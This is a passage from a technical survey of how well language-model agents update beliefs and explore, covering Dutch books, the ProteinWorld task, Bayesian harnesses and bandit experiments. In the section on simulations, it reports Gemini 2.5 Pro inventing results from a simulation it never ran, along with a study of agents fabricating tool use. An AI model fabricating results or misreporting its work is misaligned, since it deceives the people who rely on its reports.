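Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems covered so far mostly still hold. RAFA's proof concerns the probabilities the network assigns to what happens next, which a program can read directly without asking the model to state them. Goldstein objects that such internal probabilities aren't beliefs, because they don't lead to actions through an expected-value calculation. In RAFA, however, the surrounding program does that calculation.

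A program can also ask the model for the number many times and average the answers. Under Goldstein's assumptions, randomly chosen answers average to the coherent values in the last row. For A, the average of 100 answers would typically be within about one percentage point of 21%.

A regret bound doesn't require ideal rationality either. A perfect Thompson sampler is also inconsistent from one draw to the next, since it may rank one slot machine highest now and another a moment later, but its regret is still sublinear.

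Goldstein's argument does affect agents that ask once for a written probability or value and then rely on it, as RAFA's Critic may do. The three answers above differ from the weighted averages by 9, 15 and 16 points, far more than RAFA's bound allows. But the argument doesn't imply a minimum error. If all the views were within one point of each other, the answers would be within one point of the averages.

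Goldstein concedes that a model could be coherent within a single conversation. After giving 30% for A and 40% for B, it could calculate that "A or B" must be 70%. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models fail to keep their probabilities consistent in context without reasoning. Consistency would also not improve the answer here, because the coherent 70% is 24 points away from the weighted average, while the incoherent 30% was only 16 points away.

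### Coherent but wrong

If a model's stated posterior doesn't match its prior and likelihoods, a program could discard it and compute a posterior from those instead. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. They measured how far each deviates from a Bayesian update, a quantity they call the information processing gap. Some ways were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better task performance than computing the posterior exactly from the model's prior and likelihoods. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

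A model's stated belief can be more accurate than the posterior computed from its own prior and likelihoods, for example when pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose three news reports each triple the odds of an event, but all of them repeat the same poll. A program that starts from even odds and multiplies the three likelihood ratios gets odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. The poll should count only once, so the correct odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. A model that reports 0.80 looks badly incoherent when compared with its own likelihoods, but it is much closer to the correct answer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tries to correct for double counting by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, as the half-weight reasoner does.

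The prior can also be wrong, and comparing a model's own answers with each other cannot detect this. Suppose the model's posterior in the negotiation example had been the implied value of 0.789, making its four answers fully consistent. If only 30% of such negotiations end in a deal, and the likelihoods are right, the correct posterior is 0.517, which is 27 percentage points lower.

Correcting a prior requires data about real outcomes. Atwell and colleagues used such data to adjust the models' priors, then multiplied the odds of each stated posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior. This shrank the average gap between stated and implied posteriors, whereas adjusting only the priors had widened it. But the odds of the implied posterior change by that factor too, so the gap in log odds stays the same. In the negotiation example, lowering the prior from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the stated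 posterior to 0.40 and the implied one to 0.517, and the model still makes only 48% of the required update.

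## Reasoning and code execution on a simulated protein task

Consistency tests don't show how well a model would update if it were given the right prior and likelihoods. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested this in October 2026, in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented a task whose prior and likelihood fit into the prompt, so they could compute the correct posterior. They had models answer immediately, reason before answering, or reason and run code.

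### Bets with a guaranteed loss

The researchers first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were coherent by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, as in Goldstein's example. A person who gives an event probability q should be willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. A Dutch book is possible exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they break the axioms of probability.

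Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from ForecastBench and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers below in separate chats.

| Rule | Questions | Answers | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35%, 88% | $0.23 |
| A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60%, 80% | $0.20 |
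| Two wordings of one event get the same probability | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% | $0.07 |

In the Donbass example, the model would buy the 75% ticket for $0.80 and sell the 70% ticket for $0.60. If Russia holds at least 75%, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If it holds less than 70%, neither pays. The model loses 20 cents in both cases, and it loses another dollar if Russia's share falls in between.

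Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B violated almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios when the researchers asked related questions in separate chats. When the questions were in one chat, with the earlier answers visible, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The test counts any deviation as a violation, however small. The models' answers also vary at random, so a model could break the third rule even if the two wordings were identical. And not every pair of wordings is equivalent. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% chance that they would strike them down. The researchers list this as a violation, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

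Goldstein concedes that it is possible for a model to be consistent within one chat. That is enough for the protein task, because the model states its whole posterior in a single answer.

### Two environments and two oracles

In the protein task, ProteinWorld, the agent must identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. Each class has its own distribution over eight hidden attributes, and six experiments give information about the attributes. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds with random parameters and invented names, so no model could have memorized them. Each class was the true one once per world, which gave 40 runs of six experiments each. The prompt contained the prior, every distribution and all results so far, and the model replied with a probability for each class.

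In the simple version, the attributes are independent and normally distributed, and each experiment reveals one of them exactly. The likelihood of a result is then the height of a bell curve at that value. In the hard version, attributes influence one another through nonlinear formulas, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The likelihood is then an integral:

p(y | θ, ξ) = ∫ p(y | a, ξ) p(a | θ) da

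where y is the result, θ the class, ξ the experiment and a the list of attributes. This integral has no exact formula, but a computer can approximate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random attribute lists for a class and averages the probabilities they give to the result.

The other environment is the game Twenty Questions, with 40 target animals. The model may consider any animal and any yes/no question, so nobody can write down the true likelihoods. The researchers instead asked the model how probable each answer would be for a given animal, multiplied these probabilities, and compared the product with the model's rating of how well the animal fits the whole record. Like the tests in the previous section, this measures only internal consistency. Some of the disagreement may come from how the rating question is worded. Over ten answers, the product is 0.90 for an animal that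 fits each answer with probability 0.99, but 0.35 for one that fits each with probability 0.9. A model asked whether each animal fits all the answers might reasonably rate the two closer together.

In both environments, a program chooses the next experiment or question. It picks the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the current beliefs. (In Twenty Questions, it chooses from up to 15 questions that the model proposes.)

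The researchers compare the model with two ideal reasoners. The passive oracle applies Bayes' rule to the evidence that the model's run produced, and the KL divergence from its posterior to the model's measures the error in updating. The active oracle also chooses its own experiments, using its own posterior. The researchers report how much more probability this oracle gives to the true answer than the model does at the same stage. This gap includes the effect of experiments that the model chose poorly because its beliefs were poor.

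### What reasoning changes

Without reasoning, all five open models tested did badly in both environments. Every model's gap to the active oracle grew to more than 30 percentage points, and the weaker models identified almost none of the animals.

A smaller world with four classes shows the typical error of the better models. An experiment finds that an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index is −1.466. The bell curve for the class Xylocorein, with mean −0.784 and variance 0.430, has a height of 0.354 there. For Nebulase, with mean 0.943 and variance 0.808, the height is 0.0122, and for the other two classes it is practically zero. With an even prior, the posterior for Xylocorein is

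0.354 / (0.354 + 0.0122) ≈ 0.967

Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein, the correct class, a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. The evidence should have multiplied the odds by 29, but the model's answer multiplied them by only 1.8, which is 17% of the required update on a logarithmic scale. With reasoning, Gemma calculated each height step by step and gave Xylocorein 0.967.

Across the simple protein task, reasoning brought the KL divergence close to zero for all three models with a reasoning mode, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B matched the active oracle throughout. On Twenty Questions, reasoning helped all three models substantially, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

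The remaining errors on the protein task were arithmetic mistakes and cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers. An agent like RAFA would use these extra tokens many times over, because it needs several forecasts for every step.

### Simulations that never ran

Reasoning alone was not enough on the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, noted that the integral has no exact solution and proposed a Monte Carlo simulation. It had no way to run code, but it wrote as if it were running the simulation and reported made-up results. The table shows its answers for one protein after two experiments, in a small world with four classes. The last two rows are calculated from those answers, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as Filbry and colleagues do.

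| Class | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Total variation distance from oracle | | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence from oracle | | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

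When the researchers told the model not to simulate, it stopped inventing results and reasoned from the average attributes of each class. It then assigned zero probability to two classes that together should have had a probability of 0.42. The total variation distance improved, but the two zeros made the KL divergence much worse. KL divergence is the more useful measure for an agent here, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

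With access to Python, Gemini wrote a short simulation with a million draws per class and came very close to the oracle. Over all 40 runs, code execution brought both the KL divergence and the gap to the active oracle close to zero.

The researchers attribute the small remaining differences to sampling noise. However, the two calculations also interpret the task differently, and the prompt leaves some doubt about which posterior is correct, even though it is full of exact formulas. The oracle averages the likelihood of each experiment separately and multiplies the averages, as if the protein got new attributes for every experiment. Gemini's program uses the same simulated attributes for both experiments, which is right if a protein keeps its attributes. By a rough calculation, the second interpretation gives Chronocortin a probability of about 0.40 rather than 0.36.

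Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and directly used an approximation instead of inventing a simulation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found a similar problem with invented results in agents that did have tools. Among runs with wrong answers, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The surrounding software contributed to the problem. In almost all cases where a proprietary model made no tool call, it had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. An agent's operator can guard against this by checking the log of executed code instead of the model's account of it.

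Executed code can also be wrong. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) warns that language models often write code with subtle bugs and still struggle with complex sampling methods, and that people rarely validate the code for those methods. The simulation for the protein task needed only a few dozen lines.

### When the prompt does not state the model

ProteinWorld tests whether a language model can calculate a posterior from a given prior and likelihood. Posterior alignment requires much more, because RAFA's language model has to supply both from its training. Even perfect scores on ProteinWorld would not show whether a model can do that.

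For tasks that come with a full description, though, the result is encouraging. RAFA's bound keeps its √T growth if forecast errors shrink like 1/√t, and the error of a Monte Carlo estimate with n draws shrinks like 1/√n. An agent that wrote a correct simulation and used t times as many draws in step t as in step 1 would therefore meet the requirement. But anyone who can write such a full description could also write the simulation, so the language model contributes little in these cases. It would be more useful if it could turn an ordinary description of a problem into a correct prior and likelihood, which ProteinWorld does not test.

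The runs were also short, with at most six results in the record. The reported errors are averages over 40 runs, whereas posterior alignment applies to every possible record. Filbry and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the failures they found may already be out of date.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on data without telling them what process had produced it. The prompt listed past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome. The probability of the outcome depended only on how many features were present, and the data contained 50 cases for each number present. With no features or one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made perfect decisions when they reasoned. With five features, Gemini and Claude made serious errors, mainly because their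 beliefs were wrong.

These errors probably came from the models' assumptions rather than their arithmetic. Two of the five features can be present in ten different combinations, so a model that looks only at cases with exactly the same combination has about five cases to learn from instead of 50. When Sun and colleagues compared the models' beliefs with the frequencies for exact combinations, the loss from wrong beliefs shrank, which suggests that the models had assumed a different rule. Without a stated prior over rules, that isn't necessarily irrational.

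An agent with correct beliefs must also act on them correctly. When given the probabilities, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the best action if it reasoned first, but did so in only 87–90% of cases without reasoning. Training a model with rewards for accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve its decisions.

Samanta and colleagues found a related gap between beliefs and forecasts in a film-recommendation task that also has an exact posterior. The model receives up to 50 ratings from a user, who belongs to one of four types, and predicts how that user would rate another film. The prompt describes each type by its average ratings. None of the models reasoned before answering. The table shows the average total variation distance from the correct posterior over types and from the correct forecast of the rating.

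| Model | User type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The largest models inferred the user's type best, but their rating forecasts were worse than those of the smallest. If a model averaged the correct forecasts for the four types, its error about the next rating could not exceed its error about the type. The two largest models exceeded this limit, so wrong beliefs about the user cannot fully explain their bad forecasts. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the exact calculation used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. Still, RAFA's theorem requires accurate forecasts, so inferring the hidden facts well is not enough to satisfy it.

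Real research problems rarely come with stated likelihoods. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches data for surprising findings, prompts a language model for its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after a test. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that the model gives each prior without seeing the system's earlier findings. When they added the most relevant findings to the prompt, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. The correction is sensible, but nobody can compute the correct posterior for such hypotheses, so the researchers could only check whether the new priors were closer to the model's beliefs after the test.

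### Updating outside the language model

Some researchers track the hypotheses with a harness, a program around the language model, instead of letting the model update its beliefs. They use the model only to answer small questions from the harness.

BED-LLM, by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, plays Twenty Questions this way. The language model proposes possible answers, such as names of celebrities, and the program removes any that conflict with the replies so far. It gives the remaining candidates equal probability and asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

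gain = entropy of the average forecast of the reply − average entropy of the reply once the candidate is known

In an example where several celebrities are still possible, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The answer to the second question is almost as uncertain as the answer to the first, but it would remain uncertain even if the program knew who the person was.

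BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model for good questions. With GPT-4o and animals as targets, it succeeded in 93% of games, compared with 45% for simple prompting. When Choudhury and colleagues used the same method but took the beliefs directly from the model's in-context answers, the rate fell to 25%. BED-LLM achieved its gains without computing an exact posterior. It gives a candidate that barely fits the replies the same weight as one that fits them perfectly.

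*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayes' rule itself, using numerical likelihoods from the language model. Because these likelihoods may be wrong, it replaces each likelihood P with 0.7P + 0.3. If a reply is certain under one hypothesis and impossible under another, the odds then change by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, instead of becoming infinite. One wrong likelihood therefore can't eliminate the right answer, but CA-BED also underweights strong evidence that is correct.

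With DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat, CA-BED raised the success rate from 57.7% to 82.9% on Twenty Questions and from 27.6% to 46.0% on murder mysteries with five suspects. It helped GPT-5.4-nano even more on Twenty Questions, from 28.8% to 82.0%. Much of this gain seems to come from not eliminating hypotheses too early. An older method that treats every reply as decisive rose from 60.4% to 90.1% on Twenty Questions when Arnould and colleagues softened its likelihoods as CA-BED does and let it stop at 80% confidence.

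Filbry and colleagues argue that reasoning models may no longer need such harnesses. They rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt on three open reasoning models. In the prompt, they told the model to list up to ten animals that were still possible, think of up to ten questions, calculate each question's information gain and ask the best one. The single prompt worked as well as BED-LLM, and better at some stages.

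The comparison measured only how often the models found the animal, so it doesn't show that their posteriors were correct. The prompt also describes BED-LLM's method step by step, so the instructions do part of what the harness did. With 40 games per model, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the test could miss moderate differences.

One of the CA-BED experiments also suggests that a reasoning model can infer more from a conversation than a harness does. Arnould and colleagues gave finished murder-mystery conversations to DeepSeek's reasoning model and asked it to name the culprit. It was right for 94.9% of the conversations produced by simple prompting, although the original model had solved only 27.6% of those cases. It was right for only 43.0% of the conversations produced by CA-BED. Arnould and colleagues suggest that simple prompting leads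 to more direct guesses, and that the culprit is easy to identify once a guess is confirmed, so the difference may have little to do with belief updating.

Training is another way to do without a harness. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes a model on Twenty Questions to ask informative questions.

Filbry and colleagues would still keep an explicit record of the agent's beliefs, so that the beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them. Updating beliefs outside the language model can also support a proof. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a program that applies Bayes' rule to a given model of the environment and gives the language model only the resulting posterior. Two histories with the same posterior produce the same prompt, so differences in their order or wording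 cannot affect the agent's choices. The guarantee fails if the prompt includes the history itself.

Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that the agent inherits the optimality guarantees of classical planning theory. That conclusion is too strong for an arbitrary language model. In the classical theory, some optimal policy depends only on the posterior, but so can a bad policy, such as one that always takes the same action.

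The external program also has to be correct. An earlier version of the engine's algorithm left out the step that accounts for changes in the environment between observations, so its posterior was wrong whenever the environment changed. Hiding the record from the language model makes such errors harder to catch, because the record may contain signs that the program's model of the environment is wrong.

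## How prompted agents explore in bandits and laboratory tasks

Regret depends on the agent's choices, so accurate updating helps only if the agent also collects useful evidence and acts on it. Bandit experiments test both skills, because the agent sees a reward only for the arm it picks.

### Abandoning the best arm

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit with five arms. The best arm paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and most runs lasted 100 rounds. Five two-way choices produced 32 prompt designs:

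- The arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The prompt was neutral or hinted at the need to explore.
- The record listed every round or only each arm's count and average reward.
- The model named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered immediately or reasoned first.

Total reward is a poor measure of exploration over so few rounds. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's median reward was higher than that of Thompson sampling because some runs settled on the best arm early by luck. Other runs abandoned it permanently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, defined here as runs that never pick the best arm in the second half. They also measured how evenly the agent spread its choices by multiplying the number of arms by the least-played arm's share of the rounds. A score of 1 means the agent played all arms equally often, ignoring what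 it had learned.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy (always the best average so far) | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, probability for each arm | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

Only the setup in the last row explored adequately. It used the buttons, the hint to explore, the summarized record and a repeated reminder to reason. Asking for probabilities prevented suffix failures, but GPT-4 then kept playing bad arms. Suffix failures and this continued play of bad arms are practical versions of the two failures Phan and colleagues constructed, in which an agent never tries the better arm or never stops playing the worse one. An agent that has abandoned the best arm loses 0.2 per round for as long as it runs. In a test with 500 rounds, more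 than 60% of runs with the basic prompt had suffix failures, and their reward fell well below that of Thompson sampling.

Each GPT-4 figure in the table comes from only ten runs, and zero failures in ten could occur even with a true failure rate of about 25%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran the successful setup 40 times for 200 rounds and found about one suffix failure. When they replaced the summary with the full record, they found about five. That difference alone could be chance, but GPT-4 also spread its choices much less with the full record. They warn that a summary may not be available in harder problems, where an agent may try each option only once or twice.

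### When the agent sees every outcome

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, removed the need to explore by showing the agent the loss for every action after each round. The losses could change over time, so they measured regret against the best single action in hindsight instead of averaging over a prior.

Tests usually showed that GPT-4 had sublinear regret, both when the losses were random or followed a steady trend or a wave and in repeated games with two to four players. Its regret was sometimes lower than that of standard algorithms with proven guarantees.

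The tests for sublinear regret are weak, however. One checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds, and the other checks whether a fitted curve grows more slowly than T. Regret of 0.1T + √T is linear but passes both, and RAFA's bound has this form when the model's forecast error is fixed. In runs of 500 rounds with random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly like T^0.85. At that rate, a run ten times as long reduces average regret by only 29%, compared with 68% for √T.

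GPT-4 failed the tests on two kinds of sequence. In one, the lower-loss action alternated in a noisy pattern. In the other, whichever action GPT-4 gave the higher probability always had a loss of 10, and the other had a loss of 0. On the second kind, an agent that puts 70% on one action loses 7 per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5, so regret grows by at least 2 per round. Summaries also hurt performance when order mattered. On a sequence that alternated and then became constant, GPT-4 did very well with the full record and much worse with only the totals.

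Park and colleagues suggest that low regret could come from human data. Suppose each training text contains noisy evidence about somebody's preferences, such as clicks on films, followed by that person's true favourite. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, a model that fits this data perfectly picks each action with the posterior probability that it is best. After t rounds, the posterior for each action's true loss centres roughly on its average loss so far, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√t. Multiplying a draw from this posterior by t gives roughly the action's total past loss plus noise proportional to √t. Picking the action with the lowest noisy total is the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm, which has sublinear regret on any sequence of bounded losses.

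Unlike RAFA's theorem, this theorem doesn't require the agent's environment to come from the model's prior. But the model must still output exact posterior probabilities on hostile sequences that rarely or never occur in training. When the researchers fitted the noisy-choice model to GPT-4's behaviour, it predicted regret well where GPT-4 succeeded and poorly where GPT-4 failed.

They also propose training models directly on regret. Their "regret-loss" samples many loss sequences, computes the model's regret on each and gives the highest regrets the most weight, so nobody has to label the best actions. For a very simple one-layer network, they prove that minimizing a version of this loss produces a standard low-regret algorithm. Small transformers trained this way handled both sequences that GPT-4 had failed on, although GPT-4 still did better in repeated games. The researchers did not train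 a full language model this way.

A model that behaves well with full information can also do better in bandits if it is given estimates of every arm's loss. On the five-armed problem above, Park and colleagues had a program compute these estimates from the one observed loss, divided by the probability of having chosen that arm. GPT-4o's suffix failures fell from 20% to zero, though, as with the summaries, a program outside the model did part of the statistical work.

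### Newer models and reasoning

Reasoning models explore better than GPT-4 did but still have trouble. According to *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), they mix random choices with deliberate tests of uncertain options, much as people do, yet fail to explore effectively when there are four arms. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance in a game about combining elements but did worse than OpenAI's o1. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 models did worse than simple search methods on interactive tasks. The models committed too early to mediocre solutions and gained little from a larger budget. Splitting the budget into independent attempts and periodically summarizing the history both helped.

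*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names of the arms can also influence the search, in open models and a Gemini reasoning model. Using the names is reasonable if they carry information, but otherwise the bias acts like a wrong prior, and an agent may never test a good arm that has an unpromising name.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well an agent gathers evidence and how well it uses that evidence. In the task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one, which succeeds in 67.8% of games.

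To separate the skills, the researchers took the evidence each agent had collected and let a perfect Bayesian give the final answer. The sampling loss is how far this combination falls short of the best strategy, and the inference loss is how far the agent's own answers fall short of the combination:

sampling loss = success of best strategy − success of Bayesian with the agent's evidence

inference loss = success of Bayesian with the agent's evidence − success of agent

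Extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models then matched or beat people at inference, but every model gathered evidence less efficiently than people. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose which buttons to press almost regardless of what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the button it pressed had an average posterior probability of 61% by the end of the longest games, compared with 80% for its final answers.

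This qualifies the results of Filbry and colleagues, whose reasoning models computed nearly exact posteriors on simulated proteins, because a program chose every experiment in their task. A model that had to choose its own experiments might learn less even if it updated just as well.

Training and outside help can improve exploration. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a bandit benchmark by Nie and colleagues on which fine-tuning, distillation and explicit support from an algorithm all helped. *DORA Explorer* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses a parameter that rises during the run to shift the agent from exploration to exploitation.

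### Choosing laboratory experiments

Real experiments offer thousands of options and few chances to try them. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets of measured results. The tasks included improving proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts and solar-cell materials. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed 3 to 10 candidates, and the researchers looked up their results in the dataset.

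No setup reached an average score of 1 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method for each dataset scores 1. The models beat the best method on two datasets, the solar-cell materials and short self-assembling peptides. Giving the models full chemical descriptions instead of meaningless labels helped on average by about as much as one extra round of experiments, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no benefit. Some prior beliefs did harm, as when GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand in one reaction, with or without reasoning or tools.

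The researchers used two tests of whether belief changes were predictable. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace and estimated how probable the agent considered each ingredient to be part of the best candidate. The first test was the Martingale Score described earlier. The researchers corrected it for random errors in reading beliefs, which push the score down, by using the belief from one round earlier, whose reading error is independent of the later ones:

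corrected score = Cov(next change in belief, previous belief) / Cov(current belief, previous belief)

For a simulated Bayesian whose beliefs they read with noise, the correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002.

The second test compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they resolve. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of their squares. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. With the coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, the posterior probability of the 80% bias is 0.8 after one head, and the next flip will move it to 0.941 or back to 0.5. The expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.085. Someone who counts every flip twice would already assign the 80% bias a probability of 0.941 after one head. For them, the expected movement on the next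 flip is 0.129, while uncertainty is expected to rise by 0.055, so the excess movement is 0.183.

Both tests confirmed that the models overreacted to new data. The models had excess movement and negative Martingale Scores in every prompt mode and at every step, and they overreacted most to the first batch.

Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel candidates. The models mostly proposed small variations on candidates already in the prompt, even when instructed to consider the whole search space. Giving them a tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty partly helped. When the researchers also removed the record from the prompt, so that the model could learn from the data only through the tool, it favored uncertain candidates about as much as a Thompson sampler does.

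Some of that improvement is mechanical, because the model then depends on the tool's rankings. The researchers argue that the model's behaviour also changed, since its stated intentions matched its choices better. But removing the record did not clearly improve the results of the search. The finding matters for agents like RAFA, which keep their whole record in the prompt, because the record that the model needs for its forecasts may also narrow the options it considers.

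### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

A correct stated posterior doesn't guarantee low regret if the agent's choices don't depend on it. For example, an agent might write down the exact posterior for two slot machines in every round and then pick one at random. Its regret would still grow linearly with the number of rounds. The regret theorems avoid this by specifying how the agent uses its posterior to choose actions. When someone asks a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, no such rule connects the two answers.

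Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) developed tests of the connection between a model's stated probabilities and its choices that don't require knowing what the model values. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal or high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients from four medical tasks. Each model stated the probability of a condition in one conversation and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer in another.

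If the stated probability p contains everything the model knows about the condition θ, then its action a should add no information:

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

Among patients to whom the model gives a 30% probability of illness, for instance, those it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the models' actions contained information that their stated beliefs left out. Adding the action to the stated belief reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15% on average for Llama and 5–6% for the others. Some of this reduction may be due to noise, because if a model's stated number varies at random between conversations, its action can add information even when both answers come from the same underlying belief.

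An agent that chose at random would pass that test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked a second condition, that higher stated probabilities of illness shift choices towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Choices clearly met this condition in nine of the 16 combinations. The evidence was inconclusive in six others, and Llama's choices on the fever task violated the condition.

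Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with one another. Even passing every test would show only that a rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

### Posterior sampling with three language models

One way to make choices depend on beliefs is to build the dependence into the agent. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which applies Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. They divide the work among three language models:

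1. The sampler reads a written description of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and proposes one complete hypothesis about the environment.
2. The policy model acts for a whole episode as if this hypothesis were true.
3. The updater revises the description in light of what happened.

Following one hypothesis for a whole episode avoids the problem of the box-carrying robot, which switched experts halfway. The sampler also draws a whole hypothesis, as RAFA's sampling variant requires. But its draws come from prompting a language model, and nothing ensures that they follow the correct posterior.

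A prompted agent's posterior draws can go wrong in a five-armed bandit. Suppose one arm has paid out 6 times in 10 pulls and the agent has never tried a second arm. With uniform priors, their posterior means are 0.58 and 0.5. Correct draws would rank the untried arm higher 42% of the time, but a sampler that reports the means would never do so. With GPT-4o at ordinary temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), the draws often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect linear regret in longer runs. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had less regret than classic Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. The researchers ran only 20 trials, however, and a higher temperature adds randomness without ensuring that it shrinks at the right rate as evidence accumulates.

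The method worked best in a combination lock with 720 possible codes and in the word game Wordle, where it beat the other language-model agents. Sampling is easier in these games because each clue only rules out answers, so under a uniform prior the remaining ones are equally probable. In Wordle, even the best rival agent running on DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than this method running on the weaker GPT-4o.

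Random environments were harder. In RiverSwim, an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward upstream, while a small reward is always available downstream. With three positions in the river, GPT-4o had nearly linear regret. It misread probabilities, planned poorly and occasionally lost a crucial fact when rewriting the description. The reasoning model o1-mini did about as well as the classic algorithm with three positions, but its regret became linear with four. The written posterior kept assigning noticeable probability to moves that the river did not allow, and the policy model often chose badly even when the sampled hypothesis was accurate. An ordinary program that counts transitions handles both sizes easily. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

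Language models are more useful where nobody can write such a program. Arumugam and Griffiths also tested a customer-service task, in which the agent has 20 turns to find and fix a problem. GPT-4o wrote the prior itself, as a list of possible causes with probabilities, and sometimes left out the true cause. The agent then did no worse than its rivals by any statistically significant margin. When the researchers made sure the true cause was on the list and let GPT-4o choose its probability, the agent did far better than the others. This was a generous test, because someone who knew the answer had put it on the list.

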